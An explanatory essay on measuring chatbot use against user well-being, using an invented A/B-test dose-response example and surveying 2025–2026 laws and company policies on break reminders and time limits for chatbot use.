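An *A/B test* randomly gives some users the current version of a product (A) and others a new one (B). Suppose a chatbot's effect on well-being follows the invented curve 0.04d − 0.002d² SD, where d is minutes of use a day, and users of version A spend 9 minutes a day on it. Version B has better voice recognition, which adds 0.05 SD at any fixed amount of use. It is also more pleasant to talk to, so people use it for 14 minutes a day.

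At 9 minutes, version A has an effect of 0.198 SD. At 14 minutes, the curve gives 0.168 SD, and the feature adds 0.05 SD, for a total of 0.218 SD. The net gain is 0.02 SD because the longer use lowers the effect by 0.03 SD. If use had risen to just over 15 minutes, the net gain would have been zero.

One analyst of this test could report that time spent rose by 56% and call version B a great success. Another could adjust for minutes and report a benefit of 0.05 SD, which leaves out the harm from the extra use that the feature caused. A third could compare everyone assigned to B with everyone assigned to A and find a benefit of 0.02 SD. Only the third figure measures the effect of releasing version B as it is. The gap between 0.05 and 0.02 suggests that it would be better to keep the voice recognition and find out what makes people stay longer. In a real test, the developer would have to assign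 time as well as version to learn the 0.05 figure.

The result also varies with earlier use. In the next table, every group adds 5 minutes a day.

| Minutes before | Minutes after | Effect of extra use (SD) | Effect of the feature (SD) | Net (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 9 | 14 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| 18 | 23 | −0.21 | +0.05 | −0.16 |

If half of users start at 4 minutes, 30% at 9 and 20% at 18, the average effect per user is +0.034 SD. Weighting the same results by minutes gives an average of −0.034 SD. The per-user average is the right measure of how people fare overall, but it doesn't show that one user in five is worse off. Detecting the heavy users' loss of 0.16 SD also takes fewer participants, about 610 heavy users in each arm, compared with about 13,600 people in each arm to detect the average effect of +0.034 SD.

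#### Why time cannot be both the dose and the measure of success

In this example, time is the dose. If the company also measures success by time, it counts every increase in dose as a success. On the invented curve, well-being rises with time only up to 10 minutes a day. Beyond that, a team rewarded for minutes makes its users worse off whenever it improves its metric, and its heaviest users contribute most to that metric.

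Sessions per week, messages sent and the share of people who return the next day all measure exposure, so they can't show whether the chatbot is helping. A person may return every day because the chatbot helps or because they have lost the habit of calling anyone else. A fall in use is equally ambiguous, since it can mean that a student no longer needs help or that the help was poor.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. To act on this, a company needs to measure an outcome that can get worse as use increases. For a tutoring chatbot, that could be students' scores on a test taken without it. For a companion chatbot, it could be users' loneliness on an ordinary afternoon, or the number of evenings they spend with other people. The company should still track time spent as a measure of exposure, but should not set a target for it.

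### Time limits and break reminders

Several governments have set thresholds for prolonged chatbot use without waiting for dose-response evidence. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human, at least every three hours during continuing interactions. The act contains no rationale for the interval and does not define when a pause ends an interaction. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, set the same interval for a notice to every user. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging more use. Legislators dropped that requirement and narrowed the reminder to minors but kept the three-hour interval, so they probably did not derive it from evidence about minors.

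In September 2026, California added a second law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide. It will impose time limits for minors and require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported it. The bill amends the section of SB 243 that contains the three-hour reminder (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026), so operators should work from the amended section rather than the 2025 act. The limits may also affect adults, because operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

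Other American states have chosen different intervals. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists five states, including New York and Colorado, that require chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are talking to AI. Connecticut and Washington require the reminder every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that the reminders in California and Oregon include a prompt to take a break, while Washington's hourly notice does not.

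China's rules for AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. Work assistants and educational tools without such interaction are exempt. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a response to addiction and other psychological harms. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the full final text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). In that translation, Article 18 requires providers to remind all users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) presents this as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the translation that condition appears in a separate sentence about reminding people that the content comes from AI.

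The Chinese rules also require a mode for minors with the option of a time limit, but they don't specify how long the limit should be. They forbid providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Providers must assess the safety of a service at launch and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and the assessment must cover how long people use it. SB 243 requires annual reports starting in July 2027, but these cover crisis referrals and protocols, not time spent, so they can't be used to check whether three hours is a sensible interval.

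Companies have been no more precise about what counts as heavy use. OpenAI shows break reminders during "very long sessions" but did not say how long that is. In October 2025 Character.AI announced a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, as a step towards ending their access to open-ended chats the following month.

#### What would justify a threshold

None of these figures comes from a trial of chatbot use. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, even the heaviest participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and Kirk and colleagues kept sessions to about 10 minutes. Both trials enrolled only adults. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, which recruited heavier everyday users, the benefit of stopping did not detectably depend on how much time people had spent per day. Legislators may still have good reasons to act out of caution, especially for children, but they cannot cite these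 studies to justify a threshold of one, two or three hours.

The reminders also depend on the length of an unbroken session, a measure of dose that researchers have hardly studied. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 50 minutes six times a day spends five hours with it but never triggers a reminder set for two hours of continuous use. A dose-response curve based on minutes per day therefore cannot justify a rule about continuous use. Researchers would have to compare long and short sessions that add up to the same daily total.

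A daily cap should be based on the turning point, where the benefit is greatest. On the invented curve, a cap at this point (10 minutes) would give heavier users the full benefit, while a cap at the break-even point of 20 minutes would only bring them back to zero net benefit. A ban requires stronger evidence, showing that people in the group it covers are worse off on average than they would be without any access. Either rule needs a curve measured in people of the age it covers, and the decline must still appear when researchers assign the amount of use. The evidence should also account for what people do with the time they get back, because a teenager who moves to a chatbot with weaker safeguards gains nothing from the cap.

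Different evidence could justify limiting the length of a single conversation. If tests show that safeguards begin to fail after, say, 200 messages, the developer has a reason to intervene at that point, regardless of how use affects loneliness. The limit should then be set in messages rather than hours, and starting a new conversation might be as effective as taking a break.

Reminders need a separate test, because even if outcomes worsen steeply with heavier use, a reminder that everyone dismisses does nothing. SB 243 requires a reminder *at least* every three hours, so an operator could randomly assign minors whose parents consent to intervals of one, two or three hours. A month later, it would compare the groups' total use, sleep and loneliness, separately for those who were light and heavy users beforehand. Better outcomes with hourly reminders would support the interval that Washington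 and Connecticut chose for minors. The operator could submit the results with the yearly child-safety risk assessment and independent audit that SB 1119 requires, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The audit reports are confidential, so other companies would learn from the results only if the operator also published them.
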